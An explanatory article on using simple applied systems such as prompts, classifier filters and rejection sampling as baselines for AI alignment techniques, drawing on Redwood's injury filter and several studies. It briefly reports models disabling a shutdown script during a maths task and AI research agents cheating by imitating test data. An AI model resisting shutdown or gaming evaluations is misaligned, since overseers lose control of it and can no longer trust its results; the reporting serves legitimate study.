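# Simple Applied Systems as Baselines for Evaluating AI Alignment Techniques

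## What is a baseline, and why compare alignment techniques with simple systems?

An alignment technique is any method for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. These methods range from adding a few lines of instructions before a user's question to training the system on thousands of human judgements. A baseline is a system or method that researchers compare with a new technique to find out what the technique adds. The practice comes from the wider field of machine learning, where researchers often compare a large neural network with a simple statistical model, such as logistic regression, whose performance is the minimum the network must achieve to be worth using. In alignment research, a good candidate for a baseline is a system that a company could deploy today, such as a language model with an output filter or a carefully written prompt.

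### The systems involved

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. To write, it picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same question can therefore get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

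Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions or sample conversations before the user's text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, illustrate the difference with counting in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will give a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the same list will not predict 64 straight away, but it will pick up the pattern if someone continues the sequence. If C is the prompt and X the text that follows, prompting uses the model's P(X|C), the probability of X given C. Fine-tuning changes P(X), the probabilities the model gives to text in general, so that text resembling C becomes more likely.

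Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more complicated. People choose the better of two outputs, and researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which gives any output a numerical score. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, usually by estimating probabilities. For example, given a question and an answer, it might estimate a 3% chance that the answer is harmful. In a filtered language model, a classifier like this checks the outputs of the language model (here called the generator) and rejects any that score above a chosen threshold.

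### Five reference points

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions and must not give dangerous advice, such as recommending a harmful dose of a drug. Its engineers have developed a new training method to prevent such advice. They can compare the retrained chatbot with at least five things, each to answer a different question.

The obvious baseline is the unmodified model, the same chatbot without the new training. Comparing the two shows whether the method has any effect. This baseline is not always practical. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their tests with human judges because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the format of a dialogue. They instead used a version prompted with a single sample conversation as the stripped-down alternative.

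A trivial system that refuses every question is at the other extreme. It never gives dangerous advice, but it doesn't help anyone either. Nobody would deploy it, but it shows that a safety score means little unless usefulness is measured too.

The next baseline is a simple system that the company could deploy now, such as the unmodified chatbot with a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. It differs from the best existing method, which is the technique with the strongest results so far, however elaborate. Askell and colleagues made this distinction when they measured toxic language. They acknowledged that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity could reduce it much further than their prompt did, but still recommended the prompt as a baseline for testing other interventions. Researchers can compare a new technique with the best existing method to see whether it advances the field,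 and with the simple system to see whether the extra effort brings any benefit.

The last reference point is a ceiling, in which a physician reads every answer before the user sees it. That would be too slow and expensive for a public chatbot, and physicians make mistakes too, but it shows roughly how much improvement is possible.

The figures below are invented. They assume a test with 100 questions that invite dangerous advice and 900 ordinary ones.

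| System | Dangerous answers to the 100 risky questions | Useful answers to the 900 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 60 | 850 |
| Chatbot that refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot with a classifier as filter | 9 | 830 |
| Best existing training method | 6 | 840 |
| Physician checks every answer | 2 | 845 |
| New training method | 8 | 835 |

The engineers could truthfully announce that their method cuts dangerous answers by 87%, from 60 to 8. But the filter cuts them by 85%. The difference is one answer in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance, and the best existing method does better on both counts. The physician, who sets the ceiling, gives seven fewer dangerous answers than the filter, while the new method gives only one fewer. Comparing the method with the unmodified chatbot alone would not show any of this.

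### What "applied" means

An applied system works on a real model and a real task today, whereas much alignment research consists of proposals for AI systems that do not yet exist. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divides the field along this line. Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of the nonprofit Redwood Research, described applied alignment research as taking ideas about how to align AI systems and trying to make them work in practice, in the online question-and-answer session *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021).

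The distinction matters for baselines because anyone can measure an applied system's error rate. A proposal has no error rate until someone builds a version of it, so until then its supporters can compare an idealized version with the worst results of existing systems. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inner workings of models, uses "applied" more narrowly, reserving "applied interpretability" for work where a present-day task, such as monitoring for misuse, is the goal in itself. A simple applied baseline doesn't have to meet that condition. Researchers may choose the task because it resembles a future problem, as Redwood did.

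### Two statements of the idea in 2021

Redwood's first project was a filtered language model that continued fiction and was meant never to describe anyone getting injured. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, gave three reasons for working on such a modest version of the alignment problem. First, the techniques might be early steps towards those that more powerful AI will require. Second, it would be good for humanity to have some way to enforce worst-case guarantees on the strongest systems at every stage of AI development. Third, the techniques might be "useful baselines to compare more galaxy-brain techniques to", where "galaxy-brain" is internet slang for very clever and possibly too clever.

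The project's design includes several of the reference points. The unfiltered generator set the standard for quality. When human readers compared a filtered and an unfiltered continuation of the same passage, they were supposed to prefer the filtered one about half the time. This requirement also rules out the trivial system that outputs nothing, because readers would rarely prefer a blank continuation. The ceiling was slow human judgement about whether a continuation involved an injury, and the classifier had to replace that judgement at much lower cost. Shlegeris wanted a conservative classifier, which could reject many harmless continuations as long as it let no harmful ones through and the quality of the writing did not fall much.

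The post has only one sentence on baselines, but Shlegeris explained why they matter about two weeks later, when someone in a question-and-answer session asked how the project could help with AI systems more capable than people. He did not expect the process itself to carry over to such systems. But researchers had proposed more advanced forms of adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. Some of these proposals would give the human searchers powerful software tools. Shlegeris argued that anyone who hopes to overcome the weaknesses of an existing method should first establish how good that method is. He complained that machine-learning papers often claim an improvement, after which "the existing technique is actually just as good if you use it properly". Researchers have an incentive not to use it properly, since a weak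 competitor makes their own method look better. He named no papers, so his remark is a practitioner's testimony and not a measured rate. But the incentive he described is real, and it applies to alignment research as much as to any other field where publication requires a positive result.

Askell and colleagues reached a similar position after testing how well a prompt alone could make a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless general assistant. It worked better than they had expected. They called prompting "a very useful baseline" but did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour. They worried that a prompt may only lead a model to imitate some blend of its training data. A model prompted to be honest might then convincingly imitate an honest assistant while falsely implying that it could book a flight. They also doubted that prompt design would carry over easily to models trained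 by a mixture of methods, including reinforcement learning.

Both Shlegeris and Askell et al. wanted to know what the simple system could do so that they could judge later techniques, and neither proposed it as a solution.

### Why the baseline should be simple

The plainest reason is that simple systems cost less to build. A prompt requires no training, and a filter requires a classifier but leaves the generator unchanged. RLHF requires human comparisons and a further round of training. Askell and colleagues concluded that developers should reserve complex and expensive techniques, including human feedback, for goals that they cannot reach more easily in another way. To follow that advice, developers have to test the easier methods and find out which goals they can reach.

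Simple systems also contain fewer hidden choices. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind observe that each layer of complexity adds another hyperparameter (a setting that researchers pick by hand), more code and more places for bugs. A technique with five settings, each with three possible values, has 243 versions, and a researcher who tries them all and reports the best will have selected partly for luck. A prompt, by contrast, is a text that anyone can read. Two researchers at Anthropic wrote theirs ad hoc before any of the evaluations existed, so they could not have adjusted it to suit them.

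A simple baseline that nobody has tuned may still be weaker than it needs to be. In other experiments, Askell and colleagues found that a prompt made of examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse, improved performance on that test much more than their general prompt did. A new technique could therefore beat the general prompt and still lose to a better one. Researchers can make fewer mistakes with a simple baseline, but they still have to work to make it good, which was the subject of Shlegeris's complaint.

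The most important reason to use a simple baseline is to test directly whether added complexity improves results. Askell and colleagues compared three methods of increasing complexity: prompting; imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good behaviour; and preference modelling, in which it learns to tell better behaviour from worse. Preference modelling clearly outperformed imitation learning on tasks where answers could be ranked from worst to best, but it made little difference on most tasks with only two possible verdicts, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. If they had tested preference modelling alone, they could not have known which of its scores imitation learning could have matched.

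Nanda's team made this a working rule, which they call method minimalism. Researchers should start with simple methods, such as prompting or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and add complexity "only once baselines have failed", in the words of the team's summary. The team's example is an experiment on models that appear to resist being switched off. A model solves mathematics problems on a computer that is due to shut down before it has finished, and it sometimes disables the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, instead of studying its internals, and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it could not satisfy together. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. The team add that Palisade,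 a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted on occasion under the clearer instruction. The simple method therefore settled the question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a more elaborate one might help explain the behaviour of those Codex models.

What counts as simple depends on the tools a group already has. Nanda's team point out that an analysis tool that takes substantial resources to build becomes an ordinary first resort for a group that has already built it. They also say they would welcome a highly complex method that demonstrably worked, since the rule is to prefer the simplest method that succeeds.

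Some researchers think this emphasis goes too far. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between judging research on the insides of models by whether it has taught anyone something true about how a model works and judging it by whether it has improved a practical measure, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well on the first test without beating a simple baseline on any safety task, and the essay warns that researchers who try to apply both tests may end up applying only the practical one. The objection is sound for scientific understanding, and Nanda's team concede part of it. They consider baselines crucial when the contribution is a method, but when it is an insight they accept a successful and non-trivial prediction as the test. The practical test applies to alignment techniques because their proponents claim that they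 make a system behave better. A developer who could get the same behaviour from a filter has little reason to use a more complex technique.

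## What makes a comparison with a baseline informative?

A comparison shows what a technique adds only if the technique is the main difference between the two systems. The health chatbot engineers tested every system on the same 1,000 questions. If they had given the filter harder questions, or spent three months on the training method and an afternoon on the filter, the training method might have scored higher for reasons unrelated to its merits.

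### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers should measure the same behaviour in both systems, which is difficult because "safe" has several meanings. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam to make a model more cautious. For the first few words of an answer, it blends the model's word probabilities with those of a small model that already refuses harmful requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 22 stock phrases, such as "I cannot help". On two sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 16.9% to 90.8%, a gain of 74 points. When a separate model judged whether the answers were harmful, the share of harmless answers rose from 51.7% to 96.7%, a gain of only 45 points. The unmodified model had sometimes produced gibberish, which is harmless but isn't a refusal. If one group reported refusals for its technique and another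 reported harmlessness for a filter, nobody could compare the two numbers.

Both systems also need the same access to the model and data. A technique that trains on questions from the test will beat a prompt whose author has never seen them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. They forbade the agents to use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. Their monitoring still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents built training data to imitate the test.

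A comparison is also harder to interpret when the methods use different models. AlignBeam relies on a second model that has already had safety training, whereas a prompt uses no second model. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the safety-trained model with a version that had not had this training, AlignBeam's gain fell by about 25 points, so that part of the gain came from the second model's training. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier on the same 123,093 examples as a competitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But the two classifiers use different underlying models, so, as Na acknowledges, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

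A technique and its baseline should get similar amounts of computation, both in training and in use. Chen and colleagues gave every method one graphics processor and about 30 minutes of training. A comparison is unfair if, for example, the technique generates 16 answers and returns the best while the baseline generates only one. Part of the technique's advantage would then come from the 15 extra attempts, which the baseline could also have used.

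An informative comparison also requires comparable tuning effort, which was the subject of Shlegeris's complaint about researchers who do not use existing methods properly. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The AI agents saw a score after every attempt, and their reported result is the best of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

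It also matters which human proposals the agents are compared with, because the average proposal is a much weaker baseline than the best one. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

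The last condition is headroom, the room left between the baseline's score and the best score that the test can register. Without headroom, even a perfect technique can't show an improvement. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, because Redwood's baseline filter let through so few injuries that they could hardly measure the rate. Chawla and colleagues had a milder version of it when they tested AlignBeam on Qwen3-8B-Base, which already refused 84.6% of harmful requests. AlignBeam could add at most 15.4 points, and it added 7.5, about a tenth of its gain on Llama-3.1-8B. The gains differ much less as a share of the headroom, at about half on Qwen and 89% on Llama.

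### Safety at equal usefulness

Almost any safety method prevents more harm when it refuses more requests, so safety scores are comparable only between systems that are about equally useful. Chawla and colleagues tested AlignBeam and several simpler methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of requests each system refused in two harmful sets (HarmBench and AdvBench) and two harmless sets (OR-Bench and JBB).

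| System | HarmBench, harmful | AdvBench, harmful | OR-Bench, harmless | JBB, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety prompt | 10.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed opening words | 82.0 | 97.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard filter on answers | 98.2 | 99.4 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| AlignBeam | 79.6 | 94.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

The Llama Guard filter is easily the best at refusing harmful requests, but it also refuses more than a third of the harmless ones. Chawla and colleagues conclude that AlignBeam has the better balance. The table isn't enough to tell whether they are right, because it shows each method at only one setting. If the filter's threshold were loosened until it refused only as many harmless requests as AlignBeam does, it would catch fewer harmful ones than it does now, but it might still catch more than AlignBeam.

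The fixed opening, words that the developer forces at the start of every answer, is a stronger competitor to AlignBeam. It refuses slightly more harmful requests than AlignBeam, and its refusal rate on harmless ones is only one to three points higher. It also takes only about twice the computation of the unmodified model, while AlignBeam takes about five times as much at this setting. The safety prompt did not help here, but this version of Llama was not trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about how prompts would work on an ordinary chatbot.

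To compare filters properly, researchers need to know how each behaves at different thresholds, because lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless outputs. Plotting the share of harmful outputs caught against the share of harmless outputs blocked, for every threshold, gives a trade-off curve called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The invented figures below show three points on the curves of two filters.

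| False positive rate | Harmful outputs missed by filter A | Harmful outputs missed by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% |

Filter B is better in every row. But a researcher who tested A at a false positive rate of 20% and B at 5% would find that A misses half as much harm as B (10% against 20%). A second researcher who tested A at 5% and B at 20% would find that B misses a sixth as much as A. Both would report correct measurements but rank the filters in opposite orders.

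Real curves can also cross, and then the better method depends on how many false alarms a developer can accept. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict with classifiers that do not. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless texts set off an alarm, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, even where the verdict was wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. No threshold can separate mistakes like this from correct verdicts with the same score. Na found a similar pattern in the competing classifier, where 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or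 1.

The low false-positive end of the curve matters because most requests to a public chatbot are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 daily requests are harmful. The Apple team's reasoning classifier had a false positive rate of 15.3% at its default threshold, so it would block about 1,500 of the 9,900 harmless requests. At a rate of 1%, it would block 99.

A language model that either helps or refuses has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one false positive rate and one detection rate. Researchers can still compare it with a system that has a threshold by adjusting that system to the same false positive rate. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, uses this method to compare several Claude models with an automated gate that scores genetic sequences. Under one interpretation of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless records and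 caught 28.1% of the hazardous ones. At the same false positive rate, the gate caught 92.1% of the hazardous records.

Matching the gate's false positive rate to a model's does not always produce a useful comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised no false alarms, which left no point on the gate's curve to compare it with. In another reading, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 37.6% of the harmless records, a rate at which almost any reasonable gate would catch nearly everything. Comparisons at low false positive rates are more informative but rest on less data. With only 362 harmless records, about four determined the gate's 1% threshold.

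Ziegler and colleagues matched usefulness differently, because the false positive rate was a poor measure of it in their system. When the filter rejected a sentence, the generator proposed another, and readers lost nothing if the replacement was just as good. During training, they therefore set each filter's threshold so that filtering changed the generator's outputs by the same amount, and then compared false negative rates. They measured this change by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They chose a value of 0.5 nats because an early test had found no significant loss of quality at that level. By contrast, a chatbot that shows an error message instead of trying again leaves the user without an answer after every false alarm.

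### Degenerate baselines

A degenerate baseline scores very well on one measure by sacrificing something the measure ignores. The chatbot that refuses everything is one example. A filter with a very strict threshold is a less obvious one because it may still let some outputs through, but hardly any technique can beat it if researchers count only missed harms. Similarly, no technique can beat a filter that accepts everything if they count only false alarms.

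In the online discussion of Redwood's 2022 results, one participant suggested that future projects should choose tasks where both false positives and false negatives matter. A very strict threshold would then no longer be an easy way to score well. Errors would also be more common, making differences between techniques easier to measure. A member of the team agreed that this might have been wise, but said the project's classifiers did not differ much even at noticeably less strict thresholds. Choosing such a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a better technique exists.

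Existing products show why a comparison needs both false positive and false negative rates. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrail models, found that the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates, so a ranking by missed harm alone would overrate them. Na's classifier can check an answer after every sentence. At one threshold, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

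Chen and colleagues guarded against degenerate solutions in two ways. They combined each method's scores on three to five safety tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so a method that made no progress on one test got zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A model that refused everything would fail those tests, but one that refused only borderline requests might pass. Anthropic concedes that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

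### The fraction of the gap recovered

A gain of five points means more when the baseline is at 90% than when it is at 20%. Many researchers therefore report how much of the distance to a ceiling their technique covers:

gap recovered = (technique − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A value of 0 means the technique matches the baseline, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value means it does worse than the baseline.

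Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced this measure as "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. As a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, they trained a strong model on a weak model's imperfect answers. The baseline was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when the weak model was roughly as capable as GPT-2. With an additional training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%.

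The share of the gap that a technique recovers depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a model gives safe answers 60% of the time unmodified, 85% with a good prompt and 90% with a new technique, and that the ceiling is 95%. The technique recovers (90 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 86%, of the gap from the unmodified model, but (90 − 85) / (95 − 85), or 50%, of the gap from the prompted model. The prompt alone recovers 71% of the gap from the unmodified model. A developer who already uses a good prompt needs the 50% figure. Similarly, in the results of Burns and colleagues, plain training on the weak model's answers closed half of the gap, so the confidence term closed about 60% of what remained.

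The share of the gap a technique recovers also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example were a perfect score, the technique would recover 75% of the gap from the unmodified model and 33% from the prompted one. Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, develop safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. If the released model were the ceiling, the training would have closed roughly 90% of the gap.

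Researchers were still using the formula in 2025 and 2026. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates it unchanged. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports negative values for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, meaning the strong model did worse than its weak teacher. Chen and colleagues apply the formula to safety tests, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling.

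The fraction of the gap recovered is also the main measure in an earlier Anthropic project on automated research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working for a combined 800 hours reached 0.97. The researchers had chosen a pair of small models with a substantial gap between them, which left plenty of room for improvement. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. A method can therefore recover a large fraction of the gap in one setting and produce little or no gain in another.

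The formula becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a baseline of 94% and a ceiling of 95%, one additional point raises the result from 0 to 1, and a technique could easily gain that point by chance. An average can also hide what happens on individual questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes this point about methods for correcting the scores of models that have seen test questions in training. If a correction lowers the score too much on half the questions and too little on the other half, the average gap can disappear even though no question has the right score. Similarly, a technique could match the ceiling's 95% while failing on different and more dangerous questions.

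### Comparing an expensive technique with a cheap baseline

Researchers can fairly compare a technique with a baseline that uses fewer resources if they are asking whether the gain is worth the extra resources and they report what each used next to the results. The same comparison is misleading as evidence that the technique is a better idea, because the baseline might have done as well with equal resources. To support that claim, researchers have to give the baseline the same resources, perhaps through a larger classifier or more attempts at each answer.

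Na's comparison shows why speed can matter as well as accuracy. The reasoning classifier took about 10 seconds for each verdict, while Na's took 68 milliseconds, roughly 150 times less. Both were scored on F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On answers, the fast classifier scored 77.3 and the reasoning one 76.6, so the extra time brought no improvement. On users' requests, the reasoning classifier led by 78.7 to 75.9, and a developer has to decide whether nearly three points are worth the delay. The delay is easier to accept for requests, since the classifier checks each one only once, before the model answers. Taking 10 seconds to check each sentence of an answer would be too slow while the user is reading it.

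Developers also have to separate one-off costs from running costs. If a training method costs $100,000 and adds nothing to the price of an answer, while a filter costs $0.0005 per answer, the filter is cheaper until the chatbot has given 200 million answers. It also matters whether effort is measured in hours or dollars. Chen and colleagues ran five agents on each problem for up to 48 hours, while a person worked for up to eight. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so the agents' time cost at most $960, excluding the graphics processors, and the person's at most $1,200. The comparison was more uneven in another respect, because the researchers could not revise their ideas.

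An expensive technique can supplement the baseline instead of replacing it. Na suggests running the fast classifier on every case and passing only the uncertain ones to a slower model or a person. When the fast classifier set aside the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A developer could compare this combination with the fast classifier alone, counting the cost of the slower check only for the cases passed to it.

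## How does a filtered language model work, and how reliable was one built as a baseline?

The mathematics of filtering helps explain how Redwood's filtered story writer became so reliable with little loss of quality, and why its failures were so hard to count.

### Rejection sampling

In a filtered language model, a generator writes a complete output, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is unacceptable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system returns the output. Otherwise it discards the output, and the generator tries again from the same prompt. This procedure is called rejection sampling. Developers usually limit the number of attempts. Redwood's system returned nothing if 100 attempts failed.

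Suppose a knight in a story runs at a guard with his sword drawn, and the generator can continue the story in only four ways. The probabilities are invented.

| Continuation | Probability before filtering | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The guard surrenders | 40% | 73% |
| The sword cuts the guard's arm | 35% | 0% |
| The knight lowers his sword | 15% | 27% |
| The guard dies | 10% | 0% |

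A perfect filter accepts the first and third continuations, so the acceptance rate a is 40% + 15% = 55%. To get the new probabilities, divide the old ones by 0.55. In general, if P(y) is the probability that the generator produces output y, the filtered probability Q(y) is:

Q(y) = P(y) / a if the filter accepts y, and 0 if it does not

The filtered model's output distribution is the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance. Filtering leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs unchanged. For example, the output in which the guard surrenders is 2.7 times as likely as the one in which the knight lowers his sword, both before and after filtering.

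*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the general method, rejection sampling, to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1951. In his version, the sampler accepts each proposal with a probability that depends on how much more likely it is under the target distribution than under the distribution that produced it. A filter is the special case in which this probability is always 0 or 1. The same paper warns that many researchers also use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

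The number of attempts follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses needed to get heads. If the acceptance rate is a, the chance that the first acceptance comes on attempt k is (1 − a)^(k−1) × a, and the average number of attempts is 1/a, a result that *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) derives for samplers of this kind. The system needs 1.8 attempts on average at an acceptance rate of 55%, 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%. At the 1% rate, a limit of 100 attempts would leave the user without an output 37% of the time.

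### How much filtering changes the generator

The acceptance rate also determines how far filtering moves the generator's distribution. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of log(Q(y)/P(y)). Every accepted output has the same ratio, 1/a, so the average is simply:

KL(Q‖P) = log(1/a)

For the knight and the guard, this is log(1/0.55), or 0.60 nats. Redwood allowed 0.5 nats when choosing among its trained classifiers, which would correspond to an acceptance rate of 61% if the rate were the same for every prompt.

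Filtering changes the generator's distribution less, as measured by KL divergence, than any other way of meeting the same constraint. Let R be any distribution that produces only accepted outputs. On those outputs P equals a × Q, so KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) + log(1/a). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the sum is smallest when R is Q. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, therefore treat the filtered distribution as the ideal that other methods should approximate.

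They also explain why two apparently simpler methods fall short. Fine-tuning can make a forbidden output rarer, but standard methods never reduce any word's probability to exactly zero, so the output remains possible. Blocking forbidden words as the generator writes enforces the rule but distorts the text. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to begin with "The" or "A", and the forbidden word comes next 90% of the time after "The" and 10% of the time after "A". If developers block the word, half of the sentences still begin with "The", and the generator has to continue them in ways that would otherwise be rare. A filter discards most sentences that begin with "The", so they make up only 10% of the sentences it accepts.

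Plain filtering is slow when the generator rarely meets the constraint. Kim and colleagues address this with a system called GUARD, which first trains the generator to approximate the filtered distribution and then applies the filter to the trained generator. If P′ is the trained generator, a′ its acceptance rate and Q′ its filtered output, they prove that:

KL(Q‖P′) = KL(Q‖Q′) + log(1/a′)

The first term on the right measures how far the final outputs are from the ideal distribution, and the second measures wasted attempts. Since neither can be negative, bringing the trained generator closer to the ideal distribution lowers the upper bound on both. In tests where the original generator rarely met the constraint, GUARD needed far fewer attempts and stayed close to the ideal distribution.

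This result means that if the generator is already good, a more complex method that uses the same test of acceptability as the filter can reduce the number of attempts, but it cannot preserve the generator's distribution better than plain rejection sampling. The reduction is small when the filter already accepts most proposals. The guarantee covers only what the filter checks. A program can determine with certainty whether a text contains a particular word, but a classifier can only estimate whether it describes an injury.

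### From classifier errors to failures

A filtered model fails when the classifier accepts a harmful output. To find out how often this happens, let p be the share of the generator's proposals that are harmful, f the false negative rate and q the false positive rate. Harmful proposals that the filter accepts make up pf of all proposals. Harmless ones that it accepts make up (1 − p)(1 − q). The acceptance rate is the sum of the two, and the failure rate is the harmful part of that sum:

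failure rate = pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose 200 of 10,000 proposals are harmful, and a filter misses 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the harmless ones. The filter accepts 10 harmful proposals and 7,840 harmless ones, so the failure rate is 10 in 7,850, or 0.13%, compared with 2% without the filter.

False positives raise this rate slightly. If the filter had accepted all 9,800 harmless proposals, the same 10 failures would have been 0.10% of the outputs. A stricter threshold therefore lowers the failure rate only if it reduces false negatives by a larger proportion than it reduces accepted harmless outputs. A filter that rejects 90% of all proposals at random leaves the failure rate at p, because f and 1 − q are both 10%.

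### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues gave their system three sentences from a story and asked for one more. The new sentence was not allowed to introduce an injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an existing injury was worse than the reader would expect. Injuries included illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The researchers chose a simple rule so that people without special training could recognise failures and small models could perform reasonably well.

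The generator was GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion weights, which the team fine-tuned on fan fiction. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a model for analysing text, with 304 million weights. The team trained it on 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences and a continuation, which people had labelled as injurious or not. Injuries are rare in most fiction, so the team searched for passages likely to contain them. One search rule matched passages with the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and no food such as bread nearby. About 10% of the resulting snippets were injurious. To make the classifier cautious, the team treated a snippet as injurious when labellers were unsure.

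To set the threshold, the team showed people pairs of continuations and asked which was better, counting a tie as half a win for each. A score of 50% would mean that filtered and unfiltered continuations were equally good. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the filtered system's score stayed entirely above 48%. For the first classifier, this threshold was 0.174%, so the filter rejected a continuation if the classifier gave it even a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury.

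The researchers then compared filtered and unfiltered continuations of 5,000 new prompts. The filtered ones scored 49.3%, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, although the classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations. The generator could usually replace a rejected sentence, but on four prompts it failed to produce an acceptable continuation in 100 attempts, which the researchers counted as losses.

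The 49.3% score includes many cases in which the filter had no effect. If the classifier also accepted the unfiltered continuation, the researchers recorded a tie without asking anyone to compare the two, because either system could have produced either sentence. The classifier accepted roughly 73% of unfiltered continuations, so the filtered continuation must have won about 47% of the remaining comparisons to give an average of 49.3%. Where the filter intervened, the loss of quality was therefore closer to three points than one, which is still small.

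The choice of prompts also helped. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris pointed out that very little fan fiction consists of fight scenes. On random excerpts, a filtered system can therefore usually match the unfiltered one easily. He suggested that excerpts originally followed by an injury would pose a different problem. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the reliability to the strict threshold and say that it may not carry over to other open-ended tasks. If a medical question has only one correct answer and the filter rejects it, the generator cannot replace it with an equally good one.

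### The measured failure rate

To measure reliability, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones. Labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4%. The first classifier missed two. Applied to these figures, the formula gives:

- harmful proposals accepted: 2
- harmless proposals accepted: 97,586 × (1 − 0.255) ≈ 72,700
- failure rate: 2 / 72,702 ≈ 2.8 in 100,000

The fuller version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues reports that 3.0 in 100,000 continuations were injurious after filtering, or about one in 33,000. The rate without filtering was one in 41, so filtering reduced it by a factor of about 800.

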